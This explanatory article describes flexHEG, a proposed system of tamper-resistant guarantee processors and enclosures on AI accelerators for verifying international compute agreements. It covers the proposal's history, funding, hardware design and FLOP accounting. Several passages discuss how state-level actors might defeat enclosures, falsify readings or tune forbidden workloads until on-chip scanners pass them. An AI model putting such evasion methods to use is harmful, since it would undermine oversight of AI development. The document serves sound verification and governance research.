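# Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG): Tamper-Resistant AI Chips for Verifying and Enforcing International Agreements

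## What flexHEG is, who proposed it and why

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposed security system for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The system would let a chip's owner prove certain facts about the chip's work to outsiders, such as how much computation went into a model, while keeping the work itself secret. Some versions would also stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. The main intended use is in agreements between states.

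FlexHEG addresses a problem familiar from arms control. Suppose two rival states both conclude that training AI models above a certain size has become too dangerous. Each would accept a limit if it could be sure that the other kept to it, but neither will take the other's word. Inspectors could check by reading the code, data and logs in each side's data centres, but those are the secrets over which the two sides compete. Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that such openness could even speed up the race by transferring technology between competitors. A neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only whether each side complied would solve the problem, but it is extremely hard to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with that access. The paper proposes using a device on the chip in place of the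 inspector.

Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, argued that nuclear treaties became possible because there were procedures for verifying them, that AI had no reliable equivalent, and that states might not even sign an AI treaty without one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that with serious effort, verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years. One scheme it describes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run the confidential checks. FlexHEG is one of several candidates, and an ambitious one because it puts most of the checking on the chip itself.

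### Why the chips, and what already exists

Code and model files are easy to copy and hide, but hardware is harder to conceal. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI workloads, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Very few companies can make them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call accelerators a natural place to attach guarantees for these two reasons. They note that a regulator within one country could rely on cloud providers to report how customers use their chips, but between countries there may be no intermediary that everyone trusts. Petrie and colleagues concede that the approach can govern only the AI development that uses the most computation, because someone will always have access to some chips outside the scheme.

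Some of the technology that flexHEG needs is already on sale. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that encrypt a workload while it runs, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Devices with these features also perform attestation, which means that they issue statements about their identity, their software or what they have done, and sign them with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Attestation is usually used to confirm simple facts, such as whether a server is running the right software. FlexHEG extends it to claims that would matter to a treaty partner. As of April 2025, commercial confidential computing on GPUs did not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

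A chip's signature can be trusted only if its key stays secret. Under a treaty, the chips would sit in buildings that belong to the party under suspicion, which has engineers, laboratory equipment and plenty of time, so they need physical protection. A tamper-evident casing keeps traces of interference for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive casing detects interference and immediately erases keys or disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have done, provided that nobody could interfere with large numbers of them unnoticed. A promise about what chips *will* do needs a tamper-responsive casing, because otherwise the owner could later remove the component that enforces the promise and keep using the chips.

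In flexHEG, each accelerator, or a small group of accelerators, would share a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that observes the accelerator, checks claims about its work and signs the results. Guarantee processors on many devices could combine their records, so that a verifier learns only that a model took less than some number of FLOP to train (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure training computation). The design would be open source, so that every party could search it for backdoors. The checks and rules would be updateable, since nobody knows yet which limits states will want, and the processor could refuse any update not signed by the required parties. The parties would choose between verification only, in which the devices supply evidence and governments decide how to respond to violations, and enforcement,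 in which the devices themselves block forbidden work.

### From a memo to three reports

The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer and AI safety researcher. In 2024 he was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. Two documents from August 2024 set out the idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that names no author, set two conditions. First, any workable way around the compliance check, even sophisticated physical tampering, must leave the device permanently dead. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without retooling the hardware. The memo rated the maturity of each component between 2 and 6 on the standard technology readiness scale, with a target of at least 7. It suggested that compelling prototypes could be ready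 by the end of 2025.

The longer account is *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report of 23 August 2024 by James Petrie, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), and Nora Ammann and Dalrymple of ARIA. It lists rules that the chips might carry: a cap on the size of training runs or datasets, a licence requirement for computations in a certain range, compulsory safety tests during large training runs, and encryption that confines a finished model to approved devices. This version focused on enforcement. The processor would block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. To stop governments from using the updates to keep tightening the rules, the report suggested that owners might always be able to fall back on a permanently approved minimal ruleset, such as a limit on how many chips can work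 together. It also mentioned a demonstration model being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet the full security requirements.

The main statement followed in three reports, dated April 2025 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in June. All four authors wrote Part I, an overview of the system, its uses and limits, and a possible path to adoption. Petrie and Aarne alone wrote the other two. Part II covers the engineering, which they aimed to have ready for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data-centre construction that companies had planned for the second half of the decade. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), concerns diplomacy and takes up four problems: the spread of dangerous AI to malicious users, loss of human control over AI systems, military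 AI, and the balance of power between states.

### Authors, funders and supporters

ARIA commissioned the three reports, and two of the four authors worked there. The reports are therefore the developers' own case for the idea, candid about its weaknesses but not an outside assessment. Their connection with Safeguarded AI, ARIA's best-known AI project, is more personal than formal. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) describes the programme as a £59 million effort to build AI tools with mathematical guarantees of safety, and names Dalrymple as Programme Director and Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director. The flexHEG reports name ARIA as commissioner but do not mention the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become the programme's Technical Advisor and Ammann its director.

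Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, hosts both August 2024 documents on his personal website. Neither the interim report nor the three later reports list him as an author, and he is not among the 21 people thanked in Part I's acknowledgements. The memo has no byline, so it is unclear who wrote it. In an October 2024 essay, Bengio called for hardware mechanisms flexible enough to adapt to new rules, linked to the interim report in support, and thanked Dalrymple, with whom he has a professional tie through ARIA, for comments. He can fairly be described as a public supporter of flexHEG, but there is no record of him as a sponsor.

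The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has a larger part in flexHEG than the reports' bibliography suggests. Part I cites an FLI article of July 2024, "Verifiable Training of AI Models" by Anthony Aguirre and R. Millet, only as an example of related work on confidential computing. That article belongs to a separate line of research, in which Future of Life Institute (2023) had already published demonstrations, with the company Mithril Security, of hardware-backed governance on chips already in wide use. FLI did not commission the flexHEG reports, but it put money into flexHEG and employs the reports' lead author, James Petrie. The Singapore Conference on AI's *James Petrie* (2025), a contributor's profile dated 26 April, already lists Petrie as a specialist at FLI in the month shown on the reports' covers. The Oxford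 Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie* gives the current post as Compute Security and Governance Lead at FLI and places the technical work for ARIA before that job.

The money went through a grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which coordinates donations to work on long-term risks. The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) pointed applicants to the memo and the interim report and asked for prototypes within twelve months. It also invited projects that would attack the assumptions behind the design. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts the expected total at $4.1 million, of which Jaan Tallinn was to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. FLI's *2024 Grants* confirms that it took part. The largest recommended sums were about $1.34 million for two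 projects at Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design, while TamperSec and several American universities received smaller ones. The recommended sum for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, was $29,000. Neither ARIA nor the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is on the list. The budget was very small by the standards of chip development, and it paid for early components and studies.

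### The original vision and its revision

The word "flexHEG" has a strict meaning and a loose one. Dalrymple (2025) gave the strict one in *flexHEG*, a talk of 8 February, as a list of requirements that divide control of the chip between its owner and a governing authority. The division follows three standard properties of information security. Confidentiality means that no one can read your data, integrity that no one can alter them, and availability that no one can erase them or stop you from computing. The owner must be able to trust the chip completely on confidentiality and integrity, whatever firmware is installed later. The authority has power only over availability. It can forbid certain computations, and the owner cannot get around the ban even with secret help from a foreign government. A physical attack should leave the chip useless.

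Several further requirements protect the owner from the authority. Every restriction must follow a policy that the authority has openly disclosed, so there is no hidden off-switch. The chip's core functions must work without any outgoing connection, using rules received by one-way broadcast. These rules could change as often as every ten minutes, which would allow an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. The procedure for changing the rules could itself change, so that a scheme begun by one state or a few could expand to many without new hardware. An update could also permanently rule out certain kinds of future update. This last feature is especially important because it would let an owner believe that a narrow safety rule will not later become a surveillance order. One use Dalrymple sketched was a worldwide stock of 50,000 tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, modeled on taxi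 medallions.

Part I, which Dalrymple co-authored, appeared two months later. An appendix explains why he and his co-authors no longer expected the first generations of the technology to work this way. Some of their reasons concern what a chip can detect. Malicious intent is not a technical property of a computation, and many safety properties of advanced models are not defined precisely enough for a processor to test while the developer is trying to fool it. If the chip cannot make these judgments, some information has to go to people who can, which breaks the promise that authorities would learn nothing.

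Other reasons concern trust. The strict version relies on checking software, an update mechanism and physical defences that are all essentially flawless, and Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify such confidence in a technology before it has been widely used. They therefore expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors must know where the chips are and who owns them, which requires a registry. This reverses the August 2024 memo, which listed avoiding chip registries, geolocation and human inspections as one of the attractions.

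The permanent limits on future rules also posed problems. To build them, engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions in that language of terms like "backdoor" or "phoning home" (sending information back to an authority), and a bottom layer of firmware that enforces the limits and that no one can ever correct. The language must be rich enough to express unforeseen rules yet simple enough to reason about. Even then, the authors add, those with the power to set the rules might decline to limit that power, and states might see a binding international ruleset as an infringement of sovereignty.

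Dalrymple argued in his talk that software without exploitable bugs is achievable, citing a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. He also argued that AI would make the necessary mathematical proofs much less work. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. Success would weaken the objection about bugs. It would do much less to answer the objection about definitions, because a proof only shows that code meets a specification, and someone still has to specify what counts as a backdoor. Dalrymple said it was less clear that protection against physical attack is possible.

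The 2025 definition keeps the requirements that the system be transparent and updateable and that its basic functions work without phoning home. It adds arrangements under which users choose to send at least minimal information to others, and it treats enforcement on the chip as one configuration among many. The authors conclude that the devices would probably best keep the spirit of the original if they were used for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and had no mechanism for forced updates. They acknowledge that a government could still order an owner to produce the evidence. The owner's protection against an overbearing state would therefore depend on law and politics, whereas Dalrymple had wanted the hardware to provide it.

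*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, an article Ammann published later in 2025, still made enforcement part of the case, describing a processor that can block computations that break rules set through a multilateral process. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an August 2025 essay by Ammann and Dalrymple, made the more commercial argument that data-centre companies could prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged the workloads they host, and that chips could go to more countries with less risk of theft or misuse. To achieve this, the essay recommended a publicly backed, open research programme.

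## The hardware: a guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure

Petrie and Aarne begin the engineering report with 25 design requirements, several of which conflict. The device must monitor enough of the accelerator's work to check claims about it. It must resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and contain no backdoor that a rival state could use. It must also fit standard server racks, require no changes to the cooling system and almost never raise a false alarm. The number of requirements a design can meet depends first on where the new parts go.

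### Four ways to add flexHEG

The most thorough option is to build the parts into the accelerator, on the main chip or its circuit board. Signals that never leave the chip are hard to falsify. If the guarantee processor is part of the same chip, nobody can divert accelerators from the factory before the processor is installed. But the chip maker would have to do most of the work and reveal some of its proprietary design. Deep integration also makes outside audits harder, so Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the guarantee processor to a separate block whose design the maker could publish.

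Retrofitted parts come from a separate factory and go onto finished accelerators. A guarantee processor might plug into a spare expansion slot or replace an existing component. Retrofitting might be the only way to cover countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips. However, an attacker can more easily separate an added part from the accelerator it monitors, so security depends more on the enclosure.

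Firmware, the low-level code on a device's components, offers a quicker route. Accelerators already contain small processors that could take on some of the guarantee processor's work. They typically accept only firmware that the component's maker has signed, so the maker has to cooperate. Some physical attacks can defeat the signature check.

Ordinary software would be even quicker to put in place. It would run on the processors that manage the accelerators and use confidential computing to produce signed records. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on this in April 2025. Such software can record what a chip did, but it cannot prevent anything, because a developer can run a different program.

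| Route | Security | Speed | Dependence on the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Highest | Slowest; cannot reach existing chips | Very high |
| Retrofitted hardware | Good if the enclosure holds | Faster; can reach existing chips | Moderate |
| Firmware | Limited by defences already on the device | Fast | High, because the maker must sign the code |
| Software | Weak against an owner with physical access | Fastest | Low |

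The software route has looked weaker since October 2025, when Ars Technica described a physical attack called TEE.fail in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The attack exposed a key that Intel processors use for attestation, so a compromised machine could pass as secure. It also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs. Intel and AMD treat physical access as outside the scope of their protection. Moore, a security veteran, told Ars Technica this was surprising because physical access is "the entire point".

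Petrie and Aarne had already noted that Nvidia claimed no protection against sophisticated physical tampering. TEE.fail confirms this weakness and supports their decision to add an enclosure. Rob Stubbs, a reader commenting on Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), similarly said that protecting a whole system from physical attack would take the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, the hardened devices that store cryptographic keys.

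### What the guarantee processor sees and does

The guarantee processor can draw on several kinds of evidence. The accelerator's memory holds the model and its intermediate results. The instructions sent to the accelerator indicate what kind of calculation it is running, and network traffic shows how many chips share a job. Performance counters and power consumption give coarser readings to check against the rest. To hide a forbidden workload, an attacker would have to falsify all the sources in use.

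The processor also needs some computing power to repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest enough to match one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power. The processor needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, a secure source of random numbers, hardware for encryption and signatures, and storage for months of logs. It can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, which makes it realistic to publish the design and have outsiders audit it.

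A guarantee processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside the data path might receive false readings. The stronger design puts an interlock on that path, so that data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. The guarantee processor can then monitor data moving between chips, and block it if the parties want enforcement. Monitoring this traffic is important because a single accelerator in a large training run may seem to be doing routine matrix multiplication. The interlock also treats the accelerator as a black box, so designing it requires less knowledge of each manufacturer's product.

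The closer the interlock is to the main chip, the more data it can monitor and the faster it must work. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory. It can transfer 900 over NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring accelerators, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection that leads to the wider network.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred retrofit, which is at the slower end, would modify or replace the network interface controller (NIC), which connects accelerators to the data-centre network. Modern NICs handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can read an accelerator's memory directly. They can also be replaced. Amazon installs its own in Nvidia's systems and uses such cards as a security boundary between customers.

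However, a lot of traffic can bypass the NIC. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 accelerators through NVLink, so they can exchange data without it. The guarantee processor would have to check that work mainly by reading memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the readings as they pass through other components. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading memory this way. The big cloud companies also have their own networking hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

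Wang et al. (2025) built ccAI, a prototype that processes AI accelerators' PCIe traffic from a position comparable to an interlock's. It is not a flexHEG device, but it is encouraging evidence that hardware can work in that position. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements but give no results for it.

### The enclosure

Most enclosures detect entry with a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting or disturbing the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Another method, called anti-tamper radio, sends radio waves around the inside of the box and detects changes in how they reflect. Its inventors assumed that attackers could not predict the effect of their tampering. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might learn to predict it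 by studying a replica first.

Sensors that run continuously, including while the chip is in transit, need a battery. Batteries limit operating temperature and shelf life, and Immler, Obermaier and colleagues say the disadvantages of battery-backed monitoring have often hampered adoption.

The alternative is to derive a secret key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between enclosures, which a circuit measures and converts into the key each time the device starts up. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. If someone has damaged the enclosure wall, the measurements change and the circuit cannot reproduce the key, so the device can neither decrypt its data nor sign attestations.

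Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine the two methods. Once the device has its key, the same circuit switches to continuous monitoring and erases the key if it detects interference. The paper came out of a workshop, and its ten authors include Petrie and six university specialists in hardware security.

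For verification, it is enough for a tampered chip to lose its key. The chip can still calculate, but it can no longer produce credible evidence, and inspectors would ask why. A state that wants to seem compliant therefore has to conceal its tampering on every chip it misuses, so tamper-evident seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material might suffice. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

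A guarantee about future use has to hold even against a state that has openly left an agreement and no longer cares whether others detect its tampering. The enclosure must therefore disable the accelerator before an intruder can reach the controls.

Erasing a key can disable the accelerator if it cannot run without firmware encrypted under that key. But a single employee of the manufacturer might leak the firmware, and one leaked copy could unlock every chip. Physical damage is harder to undo. Engineers could add capacitors to existing designs to burn out vital circuits with a surge of voltage. Antifuses, one-time switches spread throughout the chip, would work well but require a new chip design. A third, more experimental option is a reactive film that destroys the surface of the chip with heat.

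*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) reports eight tests of destroying chips with explosives, most of them on Nvidia P100 GPUs with commercial detonators. Four destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and three left it intact or had little clear effect. Florentine F concludes that the method is reliable when the charge is well placed, but eight tests in differing arrangements cannot establish a failure rate. Florentine F had not yet connected the charge to a tamper sensor. Operators would also need permits, trained staff and approved ways to ship and dispose of the hardware.

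### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Engineers have built secure enclosures for decades, mostly around much smaller devices. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, and that nobody has extensively tested the existing techniques on high-performance AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes making tamper protection affordable and scalable for such chips as an unsolved problem.

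Heat is the most obvious difference. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must all leave the box. The barrier can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the barrier surrounds the cooling plate too, it needs openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metallised foam that blocks any straight line of sight. The radio sensors can monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

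Repairs are harder to design around, because a technician who opens a sealed box to replace a part is hard to distinguish from an intruder. They are also needed often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. One answer is to include spare accelerators and never open the box. This works better for the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than for Google's chips, which form a grid where one failure disturbs the routing.

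False alarms are expensive if the enclosure responds by destroying the accelerator inside. If each enclosure held one accelerator and raised a false alarm once a century (an invented figure), a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. A verification-only system could recover from such errors by alerting an inspector.

These problems affect how many accelerators should share an enclosure. A box around a whole server tray or rack needs less tailoring to each chip and would be quicker to deploy. But it holds more parts, so failures inside it will be more frequent. It also has more surface to defend, and a single break-in exposes every accelerator inside. A barrier around each chip avoids these drawbacks but requires much closer work with the manufacturer. The two could also be nested.

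### Time and cost

Petrie and Aarne's own figures rule out their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 for integrated hardware. They estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip makers had begun in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced the old ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If they began in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034.

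A retrofit was the only hardware route with a chance of meeting the goal. Petrie and Aarne thought a third-party programme costing $10 million to $100 million could reach deployment in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. If not, deployment would have to wait for the chip makers. The 2024 grant round of $4.1 million was less than half the low end of that range. Since the prototypes described above are separate pieces of the system, large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

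The authors suggest that AI developers might accept a price increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support, though they call these figures a rough guess. The figures are targets, and nobody can yet compare them with the price of a working enclosure.

### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and colleagues call the enclosure "tamper-proof" in their overview. O'Gara and colleagues reserve that term for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat, and no enclosure has met that standard against a state. Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-states can likely compromise the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. In April 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody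 had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM product.

The effort and money needed to break into each device are unknown but crucial. A spy may need to open only one enclosure to steal a model, while a government may need to open thousands to run a forbidden training project. If each takes weeks of expert work, the enclosures give enough protection against such a project. O'Gara and colleagues report that some of the equipment for attacking chips is becoming cheaper and more capable. But data centres replace accelerators every few years, so designers can regularly fix weaknesses and force attackers to start again.

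Petrie and Aarne reply to sceptics that flexHEG only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, with help from inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, rather than be unbreakable. That is a reasonable standard for verification, and a much lower one than in the original memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. Their historical example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is poorly chosen because it has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. The argument also helps less with enforcement, where a state can attack the hardware openly and assign thousands of specialists to the task.

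Security work not designed for treaties could still produce techniques that flexHEG needs, including better enclosures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect secret models even under physical attack. MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026) describes an American project to develop a secure GPU prototype for forward-deployed military use, not for data centres.

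### Trusting the factory

An enclosure would be useless if its manufacturer had weakened it on purpose. States that join an agreement may help design and build the devices, which would give them an opportunity to do this. Aarne and Petrie propose starting with open designs based on existing projects such as OpenTitan, and having rival experts justify every choice to one another. This should work better for the processor than for the enclosure, because engineers have few formal methods for proving that a physical barrier is sound.

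Where trust is very low, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit a backdoor that was only in its own processor. Each bloc could also supply one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie imagine duplication raising the overhead from 5% to 10%, which would meet only the cost target for the most favourable political conditions. One bloc could also sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

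Inspectors would also watch the factories and extensively test perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices. They would try to trigger the self-disablement mechanism, and would image some of the chips in great detail to compare them with the published design. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of sampling at least one.

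If 10,000 devices are compromised, the chance of sampling at least one is above 99.99%. With 100 it is under 10%, and with one it is 0.1%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against the mass sabotage that a large secret training run would require, but it offers almost no protection against the theft of one model.

A sampled device also exposes the attacker only if the test detects the flaw. If testers would spot it half the time, the 63% falls to about 39%. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on the Flashbots Collective forum, suggests measuring the detection rate by slipping deliberately altered chips into the sample, but doesn't say what should happen when a tester misses one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection.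 It recommends several layers, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips.

Some researchers would rather not depend on a shared chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, argue that mutual trust in one component is hard to establish and that nobody can patch a manufacturing flaw after deployment. They would instead put monitoring equipment on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The equipment would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic, and an auditor could later ask the owner to account for that traffic. Each side would rely on its own components and could observe what the other's equipment sent. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

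*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also avoids mutually trusted chips and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. It does not rely solely on seals, enclosure-derived keys or signing keys. Both schemes move much of the security burden from the chip to the building, which needs guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that no hidden connection exists. Cankaya and colleagues also accept that their device prevents the covert export of results from a secret computation inside the data centre, but does not directly prevent the computation itself. An interlock is meant to overcome this limit.

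## How a chip can prove or limit what it computes

Suppose a developer wants to prove to a rival state that it trained a model using less than 10^26 FLOP. The training occupied tens of thousands of accelerators for months, and each did a tiny share of the work. The guarantee processors have to establish which accelerators worked together, count each of their operations exactly once, and sign a statement that reveals only that the total was below 10^26.

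### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure in which the operator first lists every pair of devices that will exchange data. Each guarantee processor uses this list to look up the public keys of the devices it will send data to. Anyone can use a device's public key to encrypt a message that only that device can read. The keys can come from a table stored on the device or from an outside governance system. An outside system could refuse a requested connection or limit its duration and bandwidth, but it would also receive the cluster's layout before work began.

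Each guarantee processor then generates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to the approved recipients. It uses this key to encrypt everything that leaves its enclosure. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also lets recipients detect any data altered in transit. An accelerator that is not on the list cannot read the traffic, so it cannot join the training run.

Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so using one key per sender saves a lot of work. But anyone who breaks into one device obtains the keys of every device that sends to it, and could read or forge their traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries.

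The estimate of encryption overhead assumes 75 operations per byte on an Nvidia H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, all traffic to and from memory about 11%, and PCIe traffic about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might lower them. Only the PCIe figure fits within the 1–2% overhead that the authors think developers would ordinarily accept.

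### Counting FLOP without counting twice

The interlock on each device keeps a log of every device whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a FLOP count for each. The counting works as follows:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which erases leftover data.
2. Each interlock creates a new session identifier and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever data leave the device, the interlock attaches its whole log as a receipt.
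4. The receiving interlock adds any devices missing from its own log. For devices already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each device kept only a running total, B would return 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. If each device instead kept a separate entry for each accelerator, B would return 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own 2,000 on record, so it would add only B's 1,000 and get the correct total of 3,000.

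When training ends, the model comes with a log of every device that contributed. A log covering a million devices would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. The guarantee processors add up the entries and can sign either the exact total or, as Petrie and colleagues describe, only a statement that the total is below the limit.

The result is an upper bound because it includes everything an accelerator has done since its last restart, even unrelated work. An upper bound is enough to support a "less than" claim, but a developer who used the same chips for several jobs would want to restart them between jobs.

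A dishonest developer might still disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. The interlock therefore records a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of all outside data, and an auditor later confirms having inspected data with that hash. Alternatively, the device could accept only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs. The device could accept small amounts of unexplained data without these checks, as long as it kept a tally.

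The scheme assumes that each interlock can accurately measure its own accelerator's FLOP, using performance counters, instructions or power consumption. The scheme also needs to cover every path between accelerators. If the interlock were in the network card, the designers would have to find another way to track NVLink transfers or treat the whole rack as one device.

### Proving that something did not happen

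A signed total for one model does not show that the developer has no second, secret model. To show that, the developer has to account for all the work its chips could have done. This method is called compute accounting.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 FLOP a second. Over 30 days they can supply 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP. If receipts cover 2.50 × 10^25, an undeclared run there can have used at most about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of what a 10^25-FLOP model would need. But the same gap every month would add up to 10^25 FLOP in eleven months, so the verifier must track the gaps over time.

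Real accelerators also spend much of their time waiting for data. If the same data centre ran at 40% of its maximum speed, accurate receipts would cover only about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and leave 60% of the capacity unexplained. The guarantee processors would then have to show that the chips were idle or waiting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest on-chip meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that, with most methods, it is not simple to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The calculation covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

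### Four ways to check the work itself

A FLOP count measures how much computation went into a model but not what kind. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to learn more about that computation.

The most direct way to check what a chip has computed is an audit. The device stores hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments, and the developer later hands over the full memory contents, with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier version by Yonadav Shavit, in which inspectors analyse logs from a sample of chips. Audits are relatively easy to set up, but they take skilled engineers a long time and expose the secrets that flexHEG is supposed to protect. Petrie and Aarne suggest releasing the logs only after a delay or after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

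Automatic scanning uses software that looks for patterns in power use, memory and network traffic that are typical of, say, a large training run, and it keeps the details on the device. Developers do not have to change their code, but the scanner will flag some harmless jobs and miss some forbidden ones. A developer may not want to reveal a harmless job just to clear up a false alarm. A state that knows how the scanner works can adjust a forbidden job until it passes, and an open-source design makes this knowledge hard to withhold. Rescanning old logs with better software could expose such cheating later.

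Petrie and Aarne would direct the most ambitious research at declared compute graphs. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two matrices or moving a block of data, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check the results. This could support many kinds of claim without anyone outside seeing the record of operations. But at an estimated 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, a million accelerators would generate 10 gigabytes a second, too much for any one device to store, so the processors would have to analyse the record in pieces. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declaration language, the checks on individual operations and the translation tools would take about 24 person-years.

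The last option is a restricted software framework, which gives developers access to the accelerator only through approved commands. If the framework has no command for a forbidden operation, little is left to check and false alarms mostly disappear. Developers would have to adapt their programs, which would be hardest on researchers inventing new training methods.

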